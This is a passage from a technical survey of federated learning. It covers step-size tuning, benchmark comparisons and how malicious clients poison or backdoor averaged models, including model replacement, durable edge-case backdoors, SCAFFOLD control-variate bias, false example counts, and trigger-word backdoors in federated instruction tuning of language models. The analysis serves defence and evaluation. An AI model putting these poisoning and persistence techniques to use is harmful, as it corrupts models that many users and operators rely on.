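The number of local steps should minimise training time rather than the number of rounds. Wang and colleagues estimated from Google's phone system that phones download at about 0.75 MB per second, upload at about 0.25 MB per second and compute about seven times more slowly than a desktop processor, with about 10 seconds of overhead per round. In their landmark-photo task, processing one example took 0.127 seconds on a desktop processor. If a phone holds 100 such photos and the model is 10 MB, a round with one local epoch takes about two and a half minutes and a round with 16 epochs takes about 25 minutes. Sixteen epochs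 would save time only if they reduced the number of rounds almost tenfold.

The operator then adds a server step size and tunes it together with the client step size. Wang and colleagues searched over pairs of client and server step sizes for three unnamed algorithms on next-word prediction. For the first algorithm, only one pair gave more than 20% accuracy. For the second, a larger client step size needed a smaller server step size, so tuning them one at a time could have missed the best pairs. The two step sizes could be tuned separately only for the third.

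Server momentum is the next thing to try, and it is most likely to help if accuracy jumps from round to round as different clients take part. If a server step size of 1 worked without momentum, 0.1 is a sensible starting point with β = 0.9, because momentum at that setting can make the steps ten times larger. FedAdam or FedYogi is also worth trying if the inputs include many rare features.

If the final loss still gets worse with more local steps, no server optimiser will remove the bias. The operator can then try SCAFFOLD or FedDyn if the clients are hospitals, or fewer local steps, FedProx or Mime if they are phones. SCAFFOLD needs its own step-size search and probably gradient clipping, which limits the length of each gradient. Khandelwal and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Baumgart and colleagues in which SCAFFOLD often failed, and failed catastrophically without clipping. The operator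 should keep a correction only if it beats the tuned baseline over several random seeds with the same total upload.

### What independent comparisons found

Li, Diao and colleagues built the NIID-Bench benchmark to compare FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova on six image datasets and three tabular ones. In most tests, ten clients took part in all 50 rounds, with ten local epochs per round, and each result is an average over three runs. The data splits varied the labels, the inputs or the amount of data on each client.

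No method was the most accurate in every setting. FedProx was usually the most accurate when labels or dataset sizes differed between clients, and SCAFFOLD when inputs differed. In several settings, though, the gain over FedAvg was below one percentage point. The hardest split gave each client data from only one class. Differences in inputs or dataset size had little effect on FedAvg.

Some corrections can be much less accurate than FedAvg. In a two-class forest-cover task where clients held the same kind of data in different amounts, FedAvg reached 88.1% accuracy, FedProx 84.6%, SCAFFOLD 63.2% and FedNova 51.2%, which is close to guessing. FedNova's reweighting has little to correct when all clients have the same kind of data, and it probably enlarged the noisy updates of the smallest clients.

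When ten of 100 clients took part in each round, SCAFFOLD did badly on every split. Li, Diao and colleagues tried four values of μ for FedProx and reported the best accuracy, which gave it a small advantage. They note that the best μ was always small, which makes FedProx nearly the same as FedAvg, so part of its lead may come from picking the best of four similar runs. On CIFAR-10, computation took 233 seconds per round with FedProx and 193 with FedAvg.

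Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *Med-MMFL*, compared six methods on five medical datasets that combine several kinds of data, such as scans and text. Three or five clients took part in every round, and the results are averages over three seeds. Again, no method won overall. FedProx came first in 7 of the 16 artificial non-IID settings, more than any other method, and Chhetri and colleagues conclude that it is likely to be more robust on real data. But its average score over those 16 settings was within 0.02 points of FedAvg's, because its gains and losses cancelled. On the more uneven split of a task that matches X-rays to other records, it scored 4.6 points below FedAvg with three clients and 3.3 points above with five.

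FedNova scored 9% to 12% on that matching task, against 31% to 38% for FedAvg. This may be because FedNova ran on SGD with momentum, while the other methods ran on Adam. On brain-tumour scans, FedNova was the best method in four of seven settings.

FedAvg scored 81.8 when the brain scans were split by the five centres that supplied them and 80.8 when they were shuffled among five clients, so the real differences between centres did no visible harm. On chest X-rays, the best of the six federated methods scored 84.8, well below the 92.4 from training on pooled data.

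### How a Dirichlet split is made

Most of these comparisons use Dirichlet splits. The simplest version draws each client's label proportions at random. With ten equally common classes, the average client looks like this.

| | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the client's most common class | 29% | 66% |
| Classes that each make up less than 1% of its data | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| Chance that two of its examples have the same label | 18% | 55% |

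With IID data, each class would make up about 10% of every client's data.

NIID-Bench and *Med-MMFL* use another version, which takes each class in turn and divides its examples among the clients in random proportions, so the clients' datasets also differ in size. With ten clients, each holds 10% of the data on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points at α = 1 and 6.7 at α = 0.1. If every client then trains for the same number of epochs, the clients take unequal numbers of steps, and the results reflect both drift and objective inconsistency. Two papers that both report α = 0.1 may therefore have tested different problems.

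In both versions, all clients' images of a given class come from the same source. Wang and colleagues point out that such methods assume that one random process generates all clients' data, which may not be true when users are dissimilar.

### Why published rankings conflict

Unequal tuning is one reason. *FedPM* (2025) searched up to seven client step sizes but fixed SCAFFOLD's server step size at 1, while *ATR-Bench* (2025) lists 0.25. *Federated Learning with Bias-corrected LMO-based Optimization* (2025), which introduces another method called FedMuon, tried four combinations of settings for its method and three step sizes for FedAvg. On one image dataset, FedAvg's best step size was always the largest of the three, so a larger one might have done better.

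Comparing methods at the same step size isn't fair either. When Khandelwal and colleagues tuned FedAvg and SCAFFOLD separately, FedAvg did best with 0.05 and SCAFFOLD with 0.01. In one of their tests, SCAFFOLD diverged at 0.05.

Extreme label splits can also exaggerate a method's advantage. AbouNassar and colleagues report that their method's lead grew as labels became more unevenly split across clients, so an operator whose clients differ only mildly should expect a smaller gain.

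Rankings of methods are less stable when there are few clients. On the chest X-rays with α = 0.2, FedAvg led FedProx by 1.4 points with three clients and trailed it by 1.0 with five. With so few clients, a different random split can change which classes end up on the same client, so competing methods should use the same split.

The ranking can also depend on when the comparison stops. Wang and colleagues tested three algorithms on landmark photographs. One was far ahead after 1,000 rounds, but all three were about equal after 20,000. *FedGPS* (2025) reports the best accuracy at any point in training, which favours unstable methods. If a method's accuracy fluctuates around 60% with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 100 independent measurements will be about 65%. Averaging accuracy over the last rounds avoids this bias.

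### Pretrained models and normalisation layers

Two choices about the model can matter more than the algorithm, so the operator should make them before tuning. One is whether to start from a pretrained model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, FedAvg scored 62 points higher with a pretrained vision transformer than with a small one trained from scratch, and it trailed the best method by 1.4 points instead of 21. These figures come from separate experiments, so they don't isolate the effect of pretraining, but they suggest that the choice of algorithm matters much less when the model is pretrained.

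A pretrained model can also reduce communication. In their bridge-monitoring simulation, Bandaru and colleagues froze an image network trained on ordinary photographs and sent only its new final layers, which have roughly a tenth as many parameters as the frozen part. They did not test training from random weights, so the effect of pretraining on accuracy is unknown. If the clients train only a single final layer, the loss is convex for standard classifiers, and SCAFFOLD has done best on convex problems.

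The other choice concerns batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer rescales signals inside the network using their mean and variance in the current minibatch, and keeps running averages of both for use after training. Suppose a signal has a variance of 1 at each of two hospitals, but a mean of 0 at one and 4 at the other. Averaging the stored statistics gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, although the variance of the pooled data is 5. Each hospital's signal was centred on zero during training, but in the shared model one is centred on −2 and the other on 2, so the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

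Group normalisation avoids this problem because it calculates the mean and variance within each example and stores neither. Wang and colleagues used it in place of batch normalisation in all their image networks. Li, Diao and colleagues found that ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, trained less steadily than VGG-9, although the final accuracies were usually close. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about normalisation. Li, Diao and colleagues suggest averaging the batch-normalisation layer's learned parameters but keeping its statistics on each client. A hospital that joins later would then have to calculate its own statistics before using the model.

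### The same upload spent on FedAvg or SCAFFOLD

Suppose two hospitals train a model with 25 million parameters, so each model-sized vector takes 100 MB. With a limit of 1.2 GB per hospital, they can run 12 rounds of FedAvg or six of SCAFFOLD. To give an idea of which is better, the table shows the distance from the optimum in the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 5, when training starts at x = 0 with a client step size of 0.1.

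| Upload allowance per hospital | FedAvg, 1 local step | FedAvg, 2 local steps | FedAvg, 5 local steps | SCAFFOLD, 5 local steps, half the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MB | 0.408 | 0.260 | 0.198 | 0.349 |
| 400 MB | 0.200 | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.094 |
| 800 MB | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.131 | 0.016 |
| 1.2 GB | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.130 | 0.005 |

With the smallest allowance, FedAvg with five local steps is best, because SCAFFOLD has only one round and no earlier gradients to use. At 400 MB, SCAFFOLD and the best FedAvg setting are almost equal, and beyond that SCAFFOLD leads. FedAvg works best with fewer local steps as the allowance grows, so comparing SCAFFOLD only with five-step FedAvg would exaggerate SCAFFOLD's advantage.

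The example's exact gradients and simple losses favour SCAFFOLD. But hospitals that all join every round can calculate their corrections without sending the second vector, so SCAFFOLD would then have as many rounds as FedAvg.

### Tuning without central validation data

Hospitals can each set aside part of their own data for validation. For every candidate setting, each hospital tests the shared model on this data and reports how many examples it tested and how many the model classified correctly. The server needs only the totals, so secure aggregation can hide the individual results. If the objective gives every hospital equal weight, the server should average their accuracies instead. The hospitals also need a separate test set that they leave untouched until tuning is finished.

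A phone usually holds too little data to split into training and test sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that each phone randomly assign itself to the training or the test population, and the same method can provide a validation group. Testing on separate phones also measures how well the model works for people whose data it has never used.

Trying every setting on real clients would take too many rounds, so Wang and colleagues recommend starting with a simulation on similar data that the operator is allowed to hold. The simulation should copy how the real data are grouped into clients, how many examples each client has and, for language tasks, how long the texts are. The operator can then try the best few settings on real clients. These trials shouldn't be too short, since the ranking of the settings can change later in training.

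Validation results are also noisy. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2 percentage points with 400 examples and 0.6 with 4,000, and differences between random seeds add more noise. Testing all settings on the same examples makes the comparison more precise. If a correction's lead over tuned FedAvg is still within the noise, the operator should stay with FedAvg.

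## How malicious clients poison an averaged model

A FedAvg server adds the average of its clients' updates to the shared model without verifying how the clients produced them. A few clients can therefore change the model that everyone receives. Research on this problem usually assumes an honest server, many clients that train as instructed, and a minority that an attacker controls.

### What a compromised client controls and sees

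*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who has taken over the training software on one or more phones, for example with malware. The attacker controls each compromised phone's training data, its local training and the update it returns, and can change all three from round to round.

The attacker also controls the numbers that a client reports. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a client can gain weight in the average by overstating the size of its dataset. If nine honest clients hold 100 examples each and a tenth claims 9,100, the tenth gets 91% of the weight.

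Whenever the server selects a compromised client, the attacker sees the current shared model. The attacker normally can't see the honest clients' updates, although some published attacks assume this access. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, call this assumption impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the server's deadline.

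Not every attacker has this much control. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning and estimates how many phones an attacker could realistically reach with each.

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The client's training data | The update itself |
| Access needed | A way to add or relabel data | Control of the training software |
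| View of the shared model | None | Full, when the server selects the client |
| Realistic share of clients | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.01% |

Model poisoning does more damage per client than data poisoning because an attacker who controls the client's software can send any list of numbers as an update. Training on real data, even if it is badly labelled, can produce only certain updates.

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor affects only inputs with a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be added by the attacker, such as a pattern of pixels, or occur naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a road-sign model that mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Every car with that model would make the mistake, and the attacker would not have to alter any billboards. Researchers measure a backdoor by its success rate,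 the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, consider untargeted attacks easier to detect than backdoors, because they lower overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a fall from 85% to around 80% may go unnoticed, since the operator doesn't know what accuracy was possible. A backdoor can escape ordinary validation if the validation data don't contain the trigger.

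### One update can determine the average

Let w_j be the weight of client j in the current round, so that the weights of the S selected clients add up to one. With a server step size of 1, the new shared model is

x_new = x + Σ w_j Δ_j.

Suppose client a is compromised and the attacker wants the new model to be z. Solving for the client's update gives

Δ_a = (z − x − Σ_{j≠a} w_j Δ_j) / w_a.

For every z, some malicious update Δ_a moves the average to z, because FedAvg doesn't limit the length of an update. The attacker doesn't know the honest updates, but near convergence they largely cancel, so Δ_a ≈ (z − x)/w_a. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack model replacement. With ten equally weighted clients and a shared model at x = 4, a single malicious update of 30 moves the average to 7 if the honest updates cancel.

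Data poisoning is weaker because the client's own software computes an update of ordinary length, which averaging then scales down to w_a times its length. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image test, model replacement with 1% of clients compromised matched data poisoning with 20%. In a next-word task with about 80,000 clients and 100 per round, eight compromised clients were enough for an average backdoor success rate of 50% over 100 rounds, although the server would select one of them only about once in that time. Data poisoning needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of all clients (about 2,000) according to its results section. When the server selected one attacker in one round, the success rate immediately rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on ordinary text did not change.

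If the server shortens every update to a maximum length M and weights clients equally, one client can move the shared model by at most M/S in a round of S clients. Sun and colleagues used 30 clients per round, so a bound of 3 limited each client's contribution to 0.1. The cap is much looser with few clients: M/5 for one of five hospitals, compared with M/6,500 for one phone in a round of Google's Japanese keyboard training. If the server weights clients by dataset size, the cap becomes w_a M, where w_a is the malicious client's weight, so the server also has to limit the dataset sizes clients can claim.

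An attacker who takes part repeatedly can push again in every round. Suppose nine honest clients have losses of curvature 1 with a minimum at 4, and take five local steps of size 0.1, so that each covers 41% of the distance back to 4. A tenth client always sends an update of M. The shared model settles at a distance d from 4 where the two effects balance:

0.9 × 0.41 × d = 0.1 × M, which gives d ≈ 0.27M.

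The bound therefore also limits the lasting shift, but only because the honest clients pull the model back. If their losses were flat in the attacker's direction, the shift would grow by 0.1M each round.

### How differences between clients help an attacker

A neural network's weights can change in many directions that hardly affect the loss on the honest clients' data. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) exploit this with what they call edge-case backdoors, which are triggered by inputs that almost no honest client holds. In one test, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no such photographs, so the honest clients had no examples to correct the error with. Giving some honest clients correctly labelled photographs of these planes made the attack less effective, but it was still fairly strong when honest clients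 held half of the photographs.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, if small changes to an input can fool a model, a small change to one layer can give that model a backdoor. This suggests that limiting the size of updates cannot rule out backdoors. But the proof assumes that the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, which is rarely true of a real network and its training set.

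Non-IID data also make a malicious update harder to recognise, because honest clients with unusual data send unusual updates too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server has to accept such updates, since learning from varied data is the purpose of federated training. They also show that an attacker can train a backdoored model to stay within the range of the honest ones.

Rejecting outliers can therefore exclude the clients who would correct the backdoor. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, after giving ten honest clients correctly labelled images of Southwest planes. Krum never selected the attacker or any of those ten clients.

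### Why backdoors fade, and when they last

When the attacker leaves, honest training starts to undo the shift. In the example with the minimum at 4, the shift shrinks by 41% per round and falls below 1% of its original size after nine rounds. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the shift would take about 139 rounds to halve. If the honest losses were flat in that direction, the shift would remain indefinitely.

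The same pattern appears in neural networks. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain that a backdoor disappears when honest updates overwrite the parameters that hold it. A few parameters account for most of the length of the average honest gradient, so changes to the others survive longer. In their next-word test, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds, while one confined to rarely updated parameters stayed above 50% for 67 rounds.

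Backdoors with rare trigger sentences last longer because other clients seldom change the embeddings of the words in them. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' next-word prediction model, 94% of the parameters are word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. Backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner, though even a poor one remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

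An attack works better late in training, when the model has almost converged. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted in the very early rounds vanished quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last. The average honest update is large early in training and overwrites much of the model. Later, the honest updates mostly reflect individual clients' data and largely cancel out, so the model is easier to replace and the backdoor lasts longer.

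Newer attacks last even longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the compromised clients left after 400 rounds of training on a non-IID split of CIFAR-10. The new backdoor stayed effective for more than 1,000 further rounds, while two older ones gradually weakened. An operator therefore can't assume that a few extra rounds with honest clients will remove a backdoor.

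Training on a client's own clean data after the last round can also weaken a backdoor. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), which studies a malicious server instead of malicious clients, found that a few steps of this training gradually suppressed a backdoor in a question-answering model. In *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) found that personalised models resisted existing backdoor attacks, but an attack they designed for this setting succeeded against all ten personalisation methods they tested.

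### The dispute over realistic attacks

Sun and colleagues doubted that backdoors were as dangerous as the first results suggested. They trained a digit recogniser on data from 3,383 writers, and the attacker tried to make it read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike earlier tests, theirs let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits. The attack was much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were compromised. Limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped it with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even with one attacker in every round. This limit affected few honest clients, since about 90% of their updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 was not enough alone, but adding a little random noise helped.

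*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced the digit experiment. The backdoor succeeded about 88% of the time without a defence, and 16% of the time with update length bounded at 5 and noise added. The defence was weaker on three Reddit text tasks, where bounding update length left success rates of 60% to 70%.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues responded with edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs. With one attacker in every tenth round, their carefully constructed model-poisoning attacks got past a limit on update length and every other defence they tested. In a separate test, adding noise suppressed the backdoor but lowered ordinary accuracy, and it harmed accuracy on rare inputs even more. The two papers are compatible because Sun and colleagues' honest clients held data that could correct the attack, while Wang, Sreenivasan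 and colleagues' mostly did not. A limit on update length probably protects common inputs much better than rare ones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues raised a different objection, which applies only to untargeted attacks. Earlier studies often assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues' own figure for model poisoning, 0.01%, would still mean 100,000 phones. Buying them at the $25 per device the paper mentions would cost $2.5 million, before any engineering work. The paper argues that anyone with such access could make more money from bank fraud.

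They tested plain averaging with these smaller shares and found the following accuracies.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in production, but accuracy losses of nine or ten points are not negligible. Elsewhere they report losses on handwriting of about five points from data poisoning and two from model poisoning, which doesn't match the table. They also measure the model's highest accuracy during training, so their results leave out any damage after the best round.

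The results of Shejwalkar and colleagues also depend on small rounds. They selected 25 to 50 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, one 50-client round in 200 includes an attacker. With 6,500 phones per round, as in Google's keyboard training, 48% of rounds would include at least one. They acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen model poisoning against plain averaging, since one unbounded update is enough to corrupt the average.

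Their evidence for limiting the length of updates is stronger. With a limit, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of clients were compromised. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only eight clients in 80,000 to insert a backdoor under plain averaging. That is 0.01% of clients, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that untargeted data poisoning had no effect on models trained by hospitals and banks. They did not test model poisoning in this setting because they judged that contracts and professional security make it unlikely. However, an insider at one of five hospitals would have far more influence on the average than the owner of one phone.

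Chen and colleagues revisited the question with 100 clients, ten of them chosen at random in each round, and assumed that 1% to 10% of clients were compromised. They excluded scaled-up updates because scaling damaged ordinary accuracy in their tests, which would expose the attacker, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such damage. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic. Under Chen and colleagues' conditions, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several that had looked strong either lost their effect or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy.

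Some new papers still assume very powerful attackers. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 phones with 20% compromised, so each round of 100 phones included about 20 attackers. Such tests can reveal a weakness in a defence, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to exploit it.

Deployed software offers little protection in either case. Of the 14 federated platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 have no stated defence against poisoning, and most use plain FedAvg.

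### Poisoned data on honest clients

Groups that fine-tune a language model together usually freeze the model and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes clients exchanging only these adapters, which the server can average with FedAvg. Because the averaging formula is the same, the averaged adapter is exposed to the same poisoning by malicious clients as an averaged full model. *FedGraph* (2026) still calls the effect of backdoors on this kind of training underexplored.

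Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied a case with no malicious clients. The attacker publishes poisoned examples online, and honest clients collect them along with other training text. Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that this can cost $100 or less, so the cost of compromising phones is not a reliable guide to what every attack costs.

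In one study, researchers fine-tuned two language models with 7 billion parameters on question-answering data divided among ten clients. When 10% of all examples were poisoned, the models gave the attacker's answer to between 93% and more than 99% of questions containing the trigger. An ordinary word such as "Firstly" worked about as well as an artificial trigger. With only 2% of examples poisoned, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time, and accuracy on other questions fell only slightly.

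With the poisoning rate held at 10%, the attack's success rate rose from below 1% when one client in ten held poisoned data to above 60% when four did. Averaging reduces a change found in only one of ten updates to a tenth of its size, but preserves more of it as more updates contain it, up to full strength when all ten do. Two defences designed to detect a minority of unusual updates kept the success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients were affected, but failed when most were.

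The clients in these experiments held IID data, and the models were old and small by current standards. Hospitals that collect text from different sources might be less likely to pick up the same poisoned examples. But if they all add the same public dataset to their records, poisoned examples in that dataset could reach every hospital.

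## How each correction method changes what an attacker can do

Most studies of poisoning assume that the server runs FedAvg. Other methods can change what a malicious client reports, how long the server keeps using the report and how strongly honest clients' updates counteract it. Few researchers have compared attacks across training methods. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list seven earlier surveys that made no such comparison, and their own benchmark covers FedSGD, FedAvg and FedOpt but not SCAFFOLD or FedNova. Many of the effects described here are therefore derived from the methods' update rules and have not been tested experimentally.

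### A lasting bias in SCAFFOLD

With N clients in total, a SCAFFOLD server adds 1/N of each reported control variate change to its own control variate c. If a malicious client adds an offset M to the change it reports, c is wrong by M/N. Honest clients add c to the gradient in every local step, so each corrected gradient is also wrong by M/N.

Later rounds do not remove the error, because an honest client reports only how much its control variate, the average of its own gradients, has changed since its last turn. These reports keep c up to date with changes in the honest gradients but do not correct the error. It disappears only if the malicious client later reports a change that cancels it, or if the operator resets all the control variates. If the malicious client adds M at every turn, the errors add up. FedAvg, by contrast, applies a malicious update once, and honest training then gradually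 undoes it.

A poisoned model can have this effect even if the client calculates its control variate by the normal rule. Suppose, as before, that nine honest clients each have a loss with curvature 1 and a minimum at 4, and take five local steps of size 0.1. After the shared model has reached 4, a tenth client sends one update of 10 and never takes part again. Under option II of SCAFFOLD, this client reports a control variate change of −10/(5 × 0.1) = −20, which lowers c by 2. The table shows how far the shared model is from 4 afterwards.

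| Honest rounds after the attack | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.21 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.22 |

Because c is too low by 2, every honest local step moves the model an extra 0.2 in the attacker's direction. Over a round, this adds up to about 1, the same distance the original update moved the model. The model stops 2.22 from the optimum, where the honest gradients cancel the error in c.

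The effect is weaker when there are many clients. If S of N clients take part in each round, a malicious update moves the model by 1/S of the update's length, and the attacker's control variate then adds a push of about 1/N of that length in every later round. For five hospitals that all take part, each later push is about as large as the first move. If 100 of 10,000 phones take part in each round, each later push is about a hundredth of the first move.

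Hospitals that exchange only models and compute their own corrections would face the same lasting push from an attacker. But a malicious hospital could not report a control variate that disagrees with its model, so limiting the length of model updates would limit its effect on both the model and the corrections. In standard SCAFFOLD, the server has to limit model updates and control variates separately.

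Mime is less exposed to this problem because it replaces c in every round. A false gradient with an offset M adds an error of M/S to every local step that honest clients take in that round. This error is larger than SCAFFOLD's M/N, but it doesn't persist unless it also enters the server's momentum.

### What the BadSFL experiments measured

In *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed BadSFL, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on SCAFFOLD. They simulated 20 clients, half of which took part in each round, and trained for 100 rounds on label-sorted data. The attacker was active from round 10 to round 40. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, backdoor accuracy was still above 90% at round 100, 60 rounds after the attacker had left.

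Han and colleagues say that the BadSFL backdoor lasted up to three times longer than those from other attacks. The success rates of two older attacks fell below 50% after about round 60, 20 rounds after the attacker left. The factor of three compares those 20 rounds with the 60 that remained in the run, so the BadSFL backdoor could last even longer. On handwritten digits with swapped labels, the older attacks' success rates fell below 40% within ten rounds.

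Han and colleagues compared BadSFL only with four other attacks on SCAFFOLD and report no FedAvg run, so their results do not support their claim that SCAFFOLD is more vulnerable than FedAvg. They also report no version of BadSFL that leaves out the control variate, so its advantage over the other attacks could come from another component, such as the synthetic images that imitate other clients' data.

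The paper describes the attack as tampering with the control variate, but in the published algorithm the attacker reports exactly the change that option II gives for the poisoned model. The attacker also uses the server's control variate, c, to predict where the shared model will move, and trains the backdoor to survive that movement. The experiments did not test an attacker who reports a freely chosen false control variate. Such an attacker might do more damage, or might be easier to notice.

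The step sizes may also have helped the backdoor last. On CIFAR-10, honest clients used a step size of 0.001 and the attacker used 0.05. When honest clients take small steps, they undo a backdoor slowly under any method. The shared model's accuracy on ordinary inputs was only about 55% to 60%, so the result may not carry over to a well-trained model.

### The same attack on FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD

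Lyu and colleagues' study of personalised training allows a direct comparison. They simulated 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. In the simplest attack, the malicious clients trained on partly poisoned data and returned their models without scaling them up. The table shows how often honest clients' personalised models gave the attacker's chosen label to inputs containing the trigger. N-BaIoT is a dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices.

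| Dataset | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.6% | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 47.5% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 81.0% | 58.8% |
| N-BaIoT | 92.7% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

Without an attack, the rates were between 1% and 11%. The standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 5 points, so most of the differences between methods are small relative to the noise. SCAFFOLD was clearly more resistant only on CIFAR-100, where the study's four other older attacks also succeeded less often against it. Neurotoxin, for example, succeeded 38.6% of the time against SCAFFOLD and 79.2% against FedAvg. The attack that Lyu and colleagues designed succeeded at least 97% of the time against all three methods on every dataset.

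The comparison has two weaknesses. For FedAvg and FedProx, each client fine-tuned the shared model on its own data for one or five epochs before the test, while the SCAFFOLD models followed the settings in the original SCAFFOLD paper. This difference may explain some of the gap on CIFAR-100. The older attacks were also not designed for SCAFFOLD, so the table gives little evidence about what an attacker could do by exploiting the control variates.

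SCAFFOLD did worse than FedAvg and FedProx in some tests with a defence on the server. Lyu and colleagues tried Multi-Krum, which averages only the updates closest to their neighbours. On N-BaIoT, it reduced the simple attack's success rate to 10.4% with FedAvg and 14.8% with FedProx, but only to 67.7% with SCAFFOLD. On Fashion-MNIST, the rates were 10.5%, 10.6% and 29.5%. On CIFAR-10, SCAFFOLD and FedAvg were about equal, at 33.4% and 34.5%. SCAFFOLD's weaker results may be because the server can reject a client's model but still accept its change to c.

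### False counts in FedAvg and FedNova

In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) tested what happens when a FedAvg client lies about how many examples it holds. They divided 60,000 handwritten digits among 100 clients and let one malicious client claim 10 million examples, which would give it about 99.4% of the weight. They ran a similar test on Shakespeare's plays.

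A client that reported a false example count defeated plain averaging and two robust rules, the weighted median and the weighted trimmed mean. A client with more than half of the weight determines the weighted median alone. Training withstood the attack when the server capped the reported counts before applying either robust rule.

A smaller exaggeration of dataset size can also work. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave every client the same weight, although honest clients had 2,500 images each and malicious clients had 100. The malicious clients trained normally on their images. When eight of the 20 clients were malicious, they held 2.6% of the data but received 40% of the weight.

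Shi and colleagues report that this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20% under two defences that discard outlying updates, Multi-Krum and FABA. An update from 100 images isn't an obvious outlier, but it is much less accurate than one from 2,500. Flipped labels and reversed updates reduced accuracy by only 2% to 5% under the same defences. When half the clients were malicious, training with either defence failed to converge.

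*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, gives all clients equal weight so that none can gain by exaggerating the size of its dataset. This would stop the attack with 10 million examples, but it would not have helped in Shi and colleagues' test, where the server already weighted all clients equally. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) proposes adjusting the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. Dao and colleagues note that some attack studies weight clients by dataset size and others weight them equally. Studies with equal weights cannot show what a false example count would do.

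With FedNova, the server also has to trust the number of local steps each client reports, because that number sets the divisor for the client's update and affects the common factor K_eff.

| Steps the client reports | Multiplier on its own update | Multiplier on each honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the true number) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 10.9 |

Understating the step count has the same effect as scaling up the update. Overstating it makes the honest updates too long, which can make training diverge even if the malicious client's own update is close to zero. For example, if the honest updates would have moved the model to the optimum, multiplying them by 10.9 moves the model past the optimum by almost ten times the original distance. Limiting the length of the raw updates prevents neither effect, because the server applies the multipliers afterwards. These figures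 come from FedNova's formula, not from an experiment.

The server could instead calculate the number of steps from the reported dataset size, but a client could still do harm by reporting a false size. Suppose again that nine clients hold 100 examples each and a tenth claims 9,100, which gives it 91% of the weight in FedAvg. Under FedNova with minibatches of 10 and one local epoch, the claimed size raises both the client's weight and its number of steps, and the two cancel, so all ten updates count equally. However, each update is about 8.3 times as long as it should be.

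### FedProx and smaller honest steps

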